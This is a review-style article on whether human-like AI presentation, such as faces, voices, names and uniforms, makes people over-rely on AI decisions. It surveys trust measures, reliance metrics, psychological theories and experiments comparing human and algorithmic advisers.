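# Whether human-like trappings make people trust AI decisions more than they should

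## What counts as trusting an AI decision too much

Human-like trappings are features of an AI system's presentation that suggest a person but don't make its decisions more accurate, such as a face, a voice, a first name, a warm or chatty manner, and sometimes a robe or a title. AI systems recommend diagnoses, loan decisions and pension portfolios, and some make the decisions themselves. Designers can choose how human-like any of these systems seems. Researchers study how that choice affects the people who receive the decisions, especially whether it leads them to accept wrong ones they would otherwise have caught.

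Suppose a bank builds two versions of a system that predicts whether an applicant will repay a loan. Both give the same answer on every application, but the plain version prints "approve" or "decline" in a grey box, while the human-like version has a face and the name Clara and says the word in a warm voice. Loan officers who work with the human-like version report more trust in it. This doesn't show that they trust it too much, because officers may trust the plain version too little. To tell whether they trust the human-like version too much, one has to compare how they act on its answers with how accurate those answers are.

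### The trappings

Human-like trappings can be sorted into appearance, voice, name, conversational manner and signs of office. Appearance ranges from a cartoon icon to a lifelike face or a robot body. Conversational manner includes greetings, small talk, apologies and speaking as "I". Signs of office, such as a judge's robe, a white coat or the title "Doctor", differ from the rest because they suggest a person with authority. A robe might make people more likely to accept a decision without making the system seem warmer, so a finding about friendly voices may not apply to robes.

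Human-like trappings are part of a system's design, while anthropomorphism is the user's attribution of feelings, intentions or personality to something that is not human. People can anthropomorphise a bare text box, and they can see an animated face without anthropomorphising it.

Conversational manner is the hardest of the five to isolate. If a system says "I'm less sure about this one" and is in fact less accurate on such cases, the remark is informative, not just a human-like trapping. A chatbot that answers follow-up questions also gives its user more information than a printed verdict does. An experiment that compares the two changes both the manner and the information, so researchers cannot tell which one influenced people.

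### Trust, reliance, perceived fairness and deference

Studies of these designs measure at least four outcomes, and often treat one as a stand-in for another.

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's advice or decision. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See whose terms much later work uses, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help people reach their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable. Trust guides reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) go further in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, calling trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance.

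There is evidence that people's reported trust in AI can be higher or lower than their actual reliance on it. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews cases in which people say they trust an AI system but then don't use it. It also describes a cross-cultural study of moral advice in which people reported trusting AI advisers less than human ones, yet revised their judgments about as much for either. A researcher who looked only at the questionnaire would have concluded that people gave the AI's advice less weight.

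Another weakness of trust questionnaires, as Everett and colleagues point out, is that many mix items about performance ("The system is reliable") with items about character ("The system has integrity"). This matters for faces and voices because a warm voice could plausibly raise the character scores, and therefore the total, without changing people's beliefs about accuracy.

Confidence is also an unsafe substitute for accuracy when judging whether people trust an AI too much. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice raised people's confidence in their answers by about 46 points on a 100-point scale and lowered the share of correct answers by about 18 percentage points. Higher stakes reduced the rise in confidence by about 10 points but did not detectably reduce the loss of accuracy.

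Perceived fairness is how fair people think the process behind a decision was, as distinct from whether the result was right or went their way. Psychologists call this procedural justice. A rejected applicant may find the process fair and the rejection mistaken, so a rise in perceived fairness does not by itself mean that people trust the answer more.

Deference means accepting a decision because of who or what made it, without judging its merits. Reliance means following the advice for any reason. If one loan officer changes her mind after rereading the file and another changes his because the system's voice sounded sure, both count as relying on the system. To separate them, an experimenter has to record whether the officers looked at the file, or plant an error in the advice that anyone who looked would see. When the system decides by itself, people have no initial answer to change, so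 the closest equivalent of reliance is accepting the decision instead of appealing, which is worrying when the decision is wrong.

Over-reliance is following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Lee and See describe real cases of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

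Calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's accuracy on the task at hand. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds the system's capabilities and distrust when it falls short. They separately define resolution as how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust.

Trust and accuracy are measured in different units, so nobody can say whether a trust rating of 5 out of 7 is too high for a system that is right 70% of the time. But researchers can test whether trust drops when accuracy drops, and whether it drops less when the system has a face, if they include at least two levels of accuracy.

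### Measuring reliance

In most experiments on reliance, the participant gives a first answer, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI in the right cases, and 20 used this procedure. It lets researchers see what the advice changed. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decisions include no independent first answer, and that people may cling to an answer once they have given it. These experiments may therefore understate how much people would follow an AI if they saw its answer before giving their own.

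When the answer is a number, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first values a house at 200,000, hears 300,000 from the system and settles on 250,000 gives the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it in full. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that the weight can also go below 0 or above 1, and that it becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the two are equal, the weight is undefined.

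*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards an adviser's view when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. These hints about quality were the only unique predictor of the overall weight people gave to advice. A title or a white coat is also a hint about quality, whether or not the adviser is good. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a mean weight of about 0.54, or 54% of the way, among general practitioners who used AI assessments of cancer risk.

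These averages depend on which participants are included. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension portfolios, the mean weight was 0.51 among participants who changed their portfolio and 0.41 when the 77 who changed nothing were counted as zeros. If the only effect of a friendly face were that some people who would have ignored the advice followed it a little, the mean among those who changed their portfolio could fall even though overall reliance had increased.

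Users give advice too much weight when they treat it as more precise, relative to their own estimate, than it is. Precision here is roughly how tightly estimates cluster around the truth. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* uses a simple model in which the user averages their first estimate and the advice according to the precision of each. In that model, a user who gives the advice a weight of *w* treats it as *w* ÷ (1 − *w*) times as precise as their first estimate, so a weight of 0.5 implies equal precision and a weight of 0.75 implies that the advice is three times as precise. If Clara's voice moves the loan officers from 0.5 to 0.75 while the AI behind it stays the same, they now act as though the advice were three times as precise as their own judgment, and the researcher can check whether it is.

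When the answer is a choice between options, researchers count how often people switch to the AI's answer. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define the level of reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own, because when the two answers match, nobody can tell whom the person followed. Researchers also have to separate right advice from wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists the four possible results: a user whose first answer is wrong switches to right advice or fails to, and a user whose first answer is right switches to wrong advice or keeps that answer.

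Many studies also report cruder measures. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 16 of the 22 studies reported overall accuracy and eight reported the plain switching rate, but neither measure shows whether people switched on the right cases. Subjective ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show this either.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 100 loan applications, the right answer for each is either "repays" or "defaults". An AI system is right on 70, and a loan officer working without it is right on 62. They disagree on 40, and because there are only two possible answers, one of them is right in each case, the system on 24 and the officer on 16. They agree on the other 60, where both are right on 46 and both are wrong on 14. The example assumes that the officer never abandons an answer the system shares.

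| | Plain version | Human-like version |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to right advice (of 24) | 12 | 18 |
| Switches to wrong advice (of 16) | 4 | 10 |
| Switching rate over all 40 disagreements | 40% | 70% |
| Correct final decisions (of 100) | 70 | 70 |

With the plain version, the officer ends with 70 right answers: the 46 shared ones, 12 gained by switching and 12 kept by standing firm. With the human-like version, the total is also 70, but 18 are gained by switching and only 6 are kept by standing firm. Researchers who measured only accuracy would find no effect, while those who measured only switching would find a large rise in reliance and might call it a success.

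The officer is worse at telling good advice from bad with the human-like version. Switching at random on 40% of the disagreements would give about 65 correct decisions on average. The officer got 70 with the plain version, and the difference of nearly five reflects judgment. Switching at random on 70% would give between 67 and 68, and the officer with the human-like version got only slightly more than two above that. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) measure this ability in *Beyond AI advice* with d′, a statistic from signal detection theory that is zero when a person cannot tell good advice from bad. In this example, d′ falls from about 0.67 with the plain version to 0.36 with the human-like one.

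Perfect discrimination would settle all 40 disagreements correctly and give 86. Guo and colleagues offer a way to divide up the missing 16. They ask how well a person could have done with the same number of switches, had each one gone to the best available case. With the plain version, 16 perfectly placed switches would give 78. So the officer loses eight decisions by switching too seldom and eight by switching on the wrong cases. With the human-like version, 28 well-placed switches would give 82, which means four lost by switching too often and 12 by switching on the wrong cases. The human-like version has brought the amount of reliance nearer to the ideal and made its placement worse. (The ceiling of 86 assumes that the loan files contain enough to settle every disagreement. If they do not, the ceiling is lower and part of the loss is nobody's fault.)

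Published definitions of over-reliance give different results for the same table. As a share of the 16 disagreements in which the advice was wrong, over-reliance rises from 25% with the plain version to 62.5% with the face. Raees and Papangelis give a formula that divides by all disagreements instead, which yields 10% and 25%. What they call the traditional view also counts the 14 cases in which officer and system made the same mistake. Over all 30 pieces of wrong advice, the figures become 60% and 80%, and the effect of the face looks much smaller. The definitions also differ on whether the officer relies too much or too little on the plain version. By the standard of Guo and colleagues, the officer under-relies on it, following its advice in 40% of disagreements when 60% would be ideal. Schoeffer and colleagues compare the share of final decisions that match the advice, 76%, with the system's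 accuracy, 70%, and by that standard the officer over-relies on it.

Someone can also follow wrong advice without trusting the system too much. An officer who can't tell which advice to doubt does best by following all of it. The officer then accepts all 16 wrong answers but still makes 70 correct decisions, compared with 62 when deciding alone. So a fair test compares people using the human-like version with people using the plain version of the same system, not with an ideal user who never follows a mistake.

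### Crossing presentation with accuracy

The two versions in the example tie at 70, but a change in the system's accuracy could break the tie, even if the officer stayed at 62, the number of disagreements stayed at 40, and the switching rates for right and wrong advice stayed the same.

| System's accuracy | Correct decisions, plain version | Correct decisions, human-like version |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 64 | 59 |
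| 70% | 70 | 70 |
| 86% | 76 | 81 |

The human-like version leaves the officer worse off than working alone when the system is weak, but adds five correct decisions when the system is strong. Although the officers behaved identically in both experiments, an experimenter would recommend the human-like version after testing only the strong system and warn against it after testing only the weak one.

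A convincing test therefore has to vary both presentation and accuracy. At a minimum, some participants see the plain version and others the human-like one, with identically worded advice that is wrong often enough to count responses to right and wrong advice separately. A stronger design also varies the system's overall accuracy and lets participants learn it from a stated figure or feedback. Calibrated users would follow the 54% system less, rather than switch at the same rate regardless of accuracy, as the table assumes. If people with the plain version relied much less on the weak system while people with the human-like version hardly cut back, the trappings would have caused poor resolution in Lee and See's sense. Few studies could detect this because, as Raees and Papangelis observe, most measure reliance in one-off interactions and not as it develops.

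The test must also be able to show that the trappings help. Everett and colleagues warn researchers against assuming that more trust is better, but assuming that less trust is better is just as unsafe, because people often follow good advice too little. Some show algorithm aversion, preferring human judgment even when an algorithm's is as good or better, and others stick to their first answer. Berger and colleagues examined more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, which included skin cancer diagnosis, deepfake detection and predictions of rearrest. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and kept their own 80% of the time if it was wrong. The AI was right in 77% of all cases, so this caution caused more errors than it prevented.

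In the clearest example, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. On their own they were right 51% of the time, while the system was right 87% of the time, yet they still followed it too rarely. If giving the system a face had made them follow it more often, their accuracy would have risen, even if they were no better at telling when to follow it.

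## Why a human look or manner might change trust

Some theories of how people respond to machines predict that people would follow a system such as the hotel-review one more often if it had a face. Others predict that people would follow it less often, or more often until they saw it make a mistake. Each theory describes a way a face could change what people do, even though it carries no information about the system's accuracy.

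### Social habits applied to machines

Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and Youngme Moon developed the best-known theory, "computers are social actors", in the 1990s. They hold that people apply social rules to computers without thinking about it. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass attribute this to evolution, arguing that the human brain has not changed fast enough to treat a machine that behaves socially as anything but a social being. They report that people are polite to computers, treat computers with female voices differently from those with male voices, and feel that a large face on a screen is invading their space. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, call these responses mindless and argue that anthropomorphism can't explain them. In their view, people can respond this way without believing that the computer has feelings.

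On this theory, Clara's voice in the loan example triggers the habits the officer has with a pleasant colleague, such as taking her word and not contradicting her, so the officer accepts more of her answers. Because these habits act before the officer has considered the answer, they should raise acceptance of right and wrong answers alike. But Nass and Moon found that people apply gender stereotypes to computers, so a female voice could lower trust on a subject that people associate with men. The theory therefore predicts only that people will treat Clara as they would treat a woman in her job, which may or may not mean more trust.

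Its classic experiment, from 1994, used a desktop computer that had no picture or voice and called itself "this computer", not "I". The computer taught students some facts, tested them, and then praised its own teaching. Ten students rated it on the same computer and ten on an identical one in another room. The first group gave higher ratings, averaging 5.6 against 4.5, as if they were being polite to the computer. If people are polite even to bare text, the plain loan system gets some of the benefit too, and the face can only add to it. The result also suggests that a chatbot that asks users how much they trust it may get higher ratings than a separate form would, even if nobody relies on it more.

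Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 participants and found no difference between the groups, which both averaged 5.7. Heyselaar attributes this to people responding socially only to technology that is new to them. Another possibility is that both groups were polite because participants now assume all computers are connected.

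Defenders of the theory have responded in several ways. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* cites the failed replication but still expects the theory to hold for chatbots, because they are "still emerging". *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a revision in which people gradually learn separate social scripts for machines and apply those instead. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out that the original experiments mostly involved single sessions with simple computers that followed fixed rules, unlike today's personalised chatbots. In *Skin-Deep Bias* (Lau, Stark and colleagues, 2026), 215 people were interviewed for a job by a photorealistic avatar and then rejected. Applicants who shared only the avatar's race or only its gender rated the process least fair. If people favoured their own group among machines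 as they do among humans, the ratings should have been highest among applicants who shared both and lowest among those who shared neither. The paper presents this result as an extension of the theory.

Each of these revisions is reasonable, but together they make the theory very hard to disprove. If people treat a machine socially, that supports the theory, and if they don't, its defenders can say that the machine is no longer new or that people have learned a different script. The novelty version can at least be tested, because it implies that people who have just started using chatbots should be politer to them than people who have used them daily for years. If a repeat of the 1994 experiment found no such gap, that would be evidence against it.

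### Seeing a mind in the machine

In *On seeing human* (2007), Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo propose three causes of anthropomorphism. The first is how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind and seems to fit a nonhuman thing. The second is the wish to understand and predict that thing, which they call effectance motivation. The third is the wish for company, so they expect people who lack social connection to anthropomorphise more.

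Designers mostly work on the first cause, because eyes or a voice can trigger people's idea of what is human, as Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me?* explains. The other two, loneliness and the need to understand the system, depend on the user and the situation. A lonely officer, or one who cannot work out why the system declined an applicant, should see Clara as more of a person than a colleague who has plenty of company and understands the system.

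However, the theory explains only why people see a mind, not how that affects their trust. The officer might infer competence (Clara understands the file) or good will (she wants to get it right). Both would raise trust, though good will is not evidence that she can predict a default. The officer might also infer human failings such as favouritism, and trust her less. Unless researchers record which inference people draw, any change in trust will be consistent with the theory.

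*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) separates two qualities that people may attribute to a chatbot: intelligence, such as reasoning and planning, and experience, such as emotions and consciousness. According to *The Embodied Hijack*, a review, the two were related to trust in the chatbot's advice in different ways. Adding a sad expression may therefore affect different beliefs than adding fluent speech. Chatbot users seem to notice conversational flow more than signs of consciousness.

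Telling people that they are dealing with a machine may not stop these effects. The same review reports that people ascribe beliefs and intentions to systems even while acknowledging that the systems have none. *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* more cautiously notes that disclosure leaves the human cues in place but may change how people interpret them.

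The theory differs from the "computers as social actors" account on one testable point. If Clara's face raised trust without changing people's ratings of her mind, that would count against an explanation based on anthropomorphism and fit one based on habit.

### Beliefs about machines

S. Shyam Sundar, a communication researcher at Penn State, starts from what people already believe about machines. These beliefs include the machine heuristic, a rule of thumb that can be positive (machines are objective) or negative (machines lack intuition). *Machine heuristic* (2024) provides a seven-item scale for measuring it and finds that people describe machines as expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex.

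A human-like manner makes a system seem less like a machine, so it should weaken both the belief that machines are objective and the belief that they lack intuition. The effect on trust depends on which belief mattered for the task. A warm voice could increase trust in advice on a family quarrel, where people may want intuition, but reduce it in a decision on a loan application, where they may want objectivity. Neither belief is about whether a particular answer is right, so the theory gives no reason to expect people to get better at spotting wrong ones.

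The first half of this has some direct support. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar asked whether people readily trust what chatbots tell them because of their conversational style. In their experiment, 477 people asked a health question of a chatbot that was either more or less conversational and that gave them false information. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that the conversational version weakened the negative heuristic and made the false information more credible, including a claim that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. Because the chatbot's information was false, the experiment could not show whether the conversational style would have raised belief in true answers as much, or whether it made people worse at telling true answers from false ones.

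The effect is unlikely to be the same for everyone. In a study of content moderation, *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (2024), people who distrusted other humans thought better of machines. A human face makes a machine resemble the people they distrust, so it should lower their trust even if it raises the average.

Because the theory includes both a positive and a negative heuristic, a researcher can explain any result after the fact, attributing a rise in trust to a weaker negative belief or a fall to a weaker positive one. Researchers can prevent this by measuring both beliefs and stating in advance which tasks call for intuition and which for objectivity. The theory would then fail if a face shifted trust by the same amount on both kinds of task.

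### Raised expectations and eeriness

According to expectation violation, an idea from research on human conversation, people react more strongly to an outcome when it departs from what they expected. A lifelike face suggests human abilities, such as noticing that a file is odd. If the system then makes a mistake no competent person would make, people should therefore lose more trust in it than in a plain system that made the same mistake.

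So the prediction changes over time. Before the first visible error, people follow the human-like version more, whether it is right or wrong, and afterwards they follow it less, again whether it is right or wrong. A one-off experiment would catch only the first half. Lau and colleagues describe a similar reversal in hiring, where realism makes an interview feel natural but can sharpen disappointment and the sense of unfairness after a rejection. (A rejection need not be an error, of course. If a face costs the system the trust of people it rightly rejected, their trust has moved further from its accuracy.)

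A larger drop in trust is not enough to confirm the theory. Suppose trust in Clara falls from 6 to 4 on a seven-point scale after an error, and trust in the grey box falls from 5 to 4. Trust in Clara fell more, but both groups ended at 4, as they would if they had simply learned how good the system is. If trust in Clara fell to 3 instead, learning alone could not easily explain it.

The machine heuristic can imply the reverse, because someone who thinks machines are exact should be more shocked by an error from the grey box than by one from Clara, who seems human and therefore fallible. The disagreement is about which standard a human look raises, and researchers can't settle it unless they ask people what they expect before the error happens.

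The uncanny valley is a related idea about appearance. In 1970, the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people warm to robots as they become more human-like, until the robots are nearly human and seem eerie. If eeriness lowers trust, people should trust an almost human face less than a cartoon or a real person, whether or not its decisions are right. Other researchers have proposed a moral uncanny valley, in which people judge a decision more harshly when a nearly human robot makes it.

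The uncanny valley is hard to test because nobody knows beforehand where it begins, so researchers can explain any reaction to a face afterward by placing the face inside or outside the valley. *Avatar Stylization and Trust* (2024) notes conflicting findings on realism and suggests that results may depend on the exact quality of the avatar. In one line of work it cites, people saw narrow faces as more aggressive when the faces were abstract or fairly realistic, and the opposite when they were highly realistic. To test the idea, a researcher would have to rank a series of faces by human-likeness first and then look for a dip in trust. Finding no dip anywhere along a finely spaced series would count against the idea.

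### Uniforms and titles

The theories so far concern features that make a system seem human, but a robe or a title also makes it seem entitled to decide. The classic evidence comes from Bickman (1974), in *The Social Power of a Uniform*. Men dressed as a civilian, a milkman or a guard stopped people in the street in Brooklyn and gave them one of three orders. Vaia's *Bickman Obedience Study*, a study guide, gives the share who obeyed:

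| Order | Civilian | Milkman | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a paper bag | 36% | 64% | 82% |
| Give a stranger a dime for a parking meter | 33% | 57% | 89% |
| Move away from a bus stop | 20% | 21% | 56% |

The 153 pedestrians were spread over nine combinations, so each percentage represents about 17 people. The guard's advantage over the civilian was statistically significant, but the overall difference between the milkman and the civilian was not. In a second experiment with 48 pedestrians, people obeyed the guard just as often when he walked away after giving the order as when he stayed to watch.

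Bickman reasoned that the guard's power came from legitimacy, but students surveyed did not rate him as more legitimate than the other two. According to Bonsor, in *Situational Factors Research (OCR GCSE Psychology)*, another group of 189 students underestimated how many people would obey him. Asking people in a survey whether a robe would sway them may therefore miss most of its effect.

The psychologist Brad Bushman later tried the parking-meter order with different clothes, as Wilson (2017) recounts. A man dressed as a firefighter got the dime from 82% of people, a man in a business suit from 50% and a scruffy man from 45%. Firefighters have no authority over parking meters, yet people who obeyed this one often said they did so "because he told me to", which is deference. People who obeyed the other two more often said it was the right thing to do. The result suggests that dressing an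 avatar smartly may increase obedience much less than dressing it in a uniform associated with authority.

These experiments resemble AI decisions less than they seem to, because Bickman measured obedience to small orders, most of them harmless, and nobody had to judge whether an answer was correct. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, the orders were more serious but still came from a person, an experimenter who told participants to give someone what they believed were electric shocks. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled data from 740 participants across 21 versions and found that the experimenter's legitimacy was one of eight factors that affected whether people went on to the maximum voltage.

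People seem to obey machines less than they obey other people. Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *Placing robots in positions of authority*, found that people obeyed a robot experimenter less than a human one. Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, had 60 people practise finding vehicles in radar images. Whenever participants asked to move on, a coach urged them to keep practising, up to four times, in words adapted from Milgram. They kept going for an average of 1,292 seconds with a human coach, 574 with a small humanoid robot and 588 with a modified Roomba, the disc-shaped vacuum cleaner. The humanoid scored about 46 on a human-likeness scale from 0 to 100 and the Roomba less than 1, yet the humanoid did not keep people practising longer. However, any effect of seeming human may have come from the name and synthetic voice that both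 robots shared. The study also had only 20 people per coach, too few to rule out a modest effect of looks.

Other robot studies have had mixed results. McClurg (2025) reviews several in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*. People complied more with a robot security guard if they saw it as more human-like, but other experiments that varied human-likeness found no significant effect. One study found more compliance with a robot that seemed to have greater authority, and another found more with a robot that had none. In an experiment with 942 people, *Authoritative Robots* found that behaviour meant to make a robot seem authoritative increased compliance even though people thought the robot had less authority, another case in which what people reported did not match what they did.

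Few studies have directly tested clothing on robots, because most researchers have varied a robot's behaviour or personality instead, as *Evaluating Peoples Perception of Trust and Privacy based on Robots Appearance* observes. A student project by Almog, Cohen and Levy, *Does the clothing of a robot have an impact on people obedience*, found higher ratings of obedience and trust for robots in uniform. However, its 24 participants answered questions about imagined security checks, and such answers can predict behaviour poorly, as Bickman's students show.

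### Telling the theories apart

A robe could also make a procedure seem fairer for reasons other than obedience. According to the relational theory of fair procedure, people take dignified treatment as a sign that they matter. Because presentation could affect trust in so many ways, a rise in reliance cannot show which one is responsible, but the pattern of right and wrong decisions can narrow down the possibilities.

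Suppose a robe leads the loan officer to accept the system's answer unread in half of the disagreements and to judge the other half as before. The officer's rate of switching then rises from 50% to 75% when the advice is right and from 25% to 62.5% when it is wrong, which matches the human-like version in the worked example. The rate rises more when the advice is wrong because the officer used to reject more of that advice.

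Suppose instead that the face makes the officer think the system is more accurate, but the officer still reads every file as closely. Under the standard model behind d′, if switching to right advice rises to 75%, switching to wrong advice rises only to 50%. The officer then makes eight wrong switches instead of ten, and 72 correct decisions instead of 70. An experiment would need many cases to detect this small difference, but the difference separates theories in which people stop judging from theories in which they still judge but have a higher opinion of the adviser.

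The theories disagree even on whether reliance should go up or down, so only experiments can settle the matter.

| Theory | Following right decisions | Following wrong decisions | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers as social actors | More, if people would trust such a person | More, and by a wider margin | Newcomers treat a machine no more socially than experienced users do |
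| Three-factor account, plus an inference about the mind | More if people infer competence, less if they infer failings | The same | Trust changes but the perceived mind does not |
| Machine heuristic | More where people want intuition, less where they want objectivity | The same | Trust shifts equally on both kinds of task |
| Expectation violation | More at first, less after a visible error | The same | After an error, trust never falls below that in the plain version |
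| Uncanny valley | Less when the face is almost human | The same | No dip in trust along a series of faces ranked beforehand |
| Symbols of authority | More | More, and by a wider margin | People reject wrong decisions as often with the robe as without it |

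## Experiments comparing human and machine advisers

The most obvious reason to expect a face to raise trust is that people may trust other people more than machines, and a machine that seems human might gain some of that trust. Experiments that compare human and machine advisers test only the first part of this argument, because they vary who gives the advice, or who people think gives it, but not how a machine looks or sounds. A loan officer who likes Clara's voice still knows that Clara is software, so even a strong preference for human advisers wouldn't show that the voice raises trust. But if people don't prefer human advisers, the argument fails.

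### Seeing a machine make mistakes

The belief that people distrust machines owes much to *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first of its five experiments, 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer and predicted how real students had ranked in their class, using facts such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts. Participants first saw how far off the model was on 15 predictions, how far off they were on 15 of their own, both, or neither. They then chose whether their pay for ten more students would depend on the model's predictions or their own, at a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the student's actual rank.

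People would have earned $1.78 on average by choosing the model, compared with $1.38 by relying on their own predictions. Yet those who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same in three further experiments. In two of them, people ranked US states by number of airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. In another, people chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's, so attachment to their own judgment can't fully explain the result.

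Across all five experiments, 741 people saw both the human's and the model's records, and for 610 of them the model did better. Even those who had seen the model do better chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform. This difference was not statistically significant in one of the four experiments that allowed the comparison.

In the first experiment, participants rated their confidence in the model and in themselves on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who had seen neither the model's record nor their own rated the model at 3.04 and themselves at 2.70. Those who had seen both records gave ratings of 2.63 and 2.66. So the people with more information had a less accurate view of which forecaster was better. The model's errors were smaller than their own but lowered their confidence more, as one would expect if people think machines should be exact.

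### The same advice under two labels

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) kept the advice identical and changed only its stated source. They measured how far participants followed it using the weight of advice, which runs from 0 (ignored) to 1 (adopted in full). The advice was always an average of earlier participants' answers, so the researchers could truthfully credit it to either people or an algorithm.

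| Task | Participants | Weight when credited to an algorithm | Weight when credited to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing someone's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecasting where songs would rank in the charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting how much someone would like a possible date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Logg and colleagues showed the dating task to 119 academic researchers, who predicted on average that people would give the human advice 14 percentage points more weight than the algorithm's, but people gave it about 12 points less. In a later experiment, 39 of 52 students chose to get advice from an algorithm rather than from another participant.

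In the photograph task, the algorithm label made people's estimates more accurate. The advice was 163 pounds and the person weighed 164, but people moved their estimates less than halfway towards the advice under either label. They relied on the advice too little, and the algorithm label made them rely on it more. Because the advice was good, the experiment couldn't show whether the label also makes people follow bad advice.

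Chevrier and colleagues (2024) found that people were more likely to follow poor advice from an algorithm than from a human, and earned less as a result. The researchers call this algorithmic credulity. By contrast, Leib and colleagues (2024) found that people followed advice encouraging dishonesty about as often whether or not they knew it came from an AI. Irlenbusch (2026) covers both studies in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments.

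### Explaining the difference

The two famous results conflict less than their titles suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues showed many of their participants the model's mistakes, while in the experiments on labels people never learned how good the advice had been. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in Dietvorst's experiments who had seen no mistakes chose the model more often than the human. People seem to start with a fairly high opinion of machines and lower it when they see errors. But in a forecasting task that Irlenbusch describes, experience and feedback made people more willing to use an algorithm, because they learned how it compared with the alternative.

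The kind of task may also matter. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) argue that people rely on algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. This fits older findings, reviewed by Logg and colleagues, that people relied on friends more than on recommender systems when choosing books, films and jokes. It doesn't fit the dating task well. Romantic attraction was the most subjective topic Logg and colleagues could think of, yet people still relied more on advice labelled as coming from an algorithm. Perhaps people want a human's help in satisfying their own tastes but not in predicting a stranger's. Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* reports a similar suggestion that people favour algorithms in decisions for others and humans in decisions for themselves. That could explain the dating result, but it doesn't apply to guessing a person's weight from a photograph, which isn't a decision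 for anybody.

A third difference is whose estimate the algorithm's is compared with. Logg and colleagues asked 403 people to choose between an algorithm's estimate and either their own or another participant's, and the preference for the algorithm was weaker when the alternative was their own estimate. Irlenbusch describes experiments in which people made too little use of superior agents, both human and AI, apparently because they wanted to keep control. If a loan officer ignores a good system for this reason, giving it a face might not help, because she would ignore a good colleague too.

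Logg and colleagues found that national security professionals who regularly make forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made the professionals less accurate. According to research that Irlenbusch cites, experienced workers resist algorithms partly because they feel more accountable for what happens if they accept inaccurate advice.

The experiments on labels also compared the algorithm with ordinary participants who had no special skill. People may well have expected, reasonably, that an algorithm would do better than strangers. They might not expect it to do better than a doctor. In one older experiment, people who imagined being patients followed a recommendation to have an operation more often when it came from a doctor than from a computer. According to Irlenbusch, Bayer and Renou (2026) used a reasoning game to separate the effect of a partner's expertise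 from the effect of the partner being human. On hard problems, people did better with either an AI partner or a human expert than with an ordinary human partner, because they knew that the AI or expert reasoned correctly.

*In Praise of Computation* reports that people asked to choose between a human and an algorithm were about equally divided across diverse settings. Many shifted towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not change their choice.

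### Advisers that argue their case

Most of these experiments gave people a bare number or a short recommendation, whereas a chatbot can explain itself and answer objections. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people discussed questions with an adviser by text. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those again. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for, whether or not it was right.

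In one experiment, researchers recruited 263 decision-makers online. The adviser was either another participant or GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, and the decision-makers saw the correct answer after each conversation. Their final answers matched the AI's 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time, including conversations in which the two sides had agreed from the start. When decision-makers disagreed with an adviser in their first conversation, they switched to the AI's answer 83% of the time and to the human's 50% of the time.

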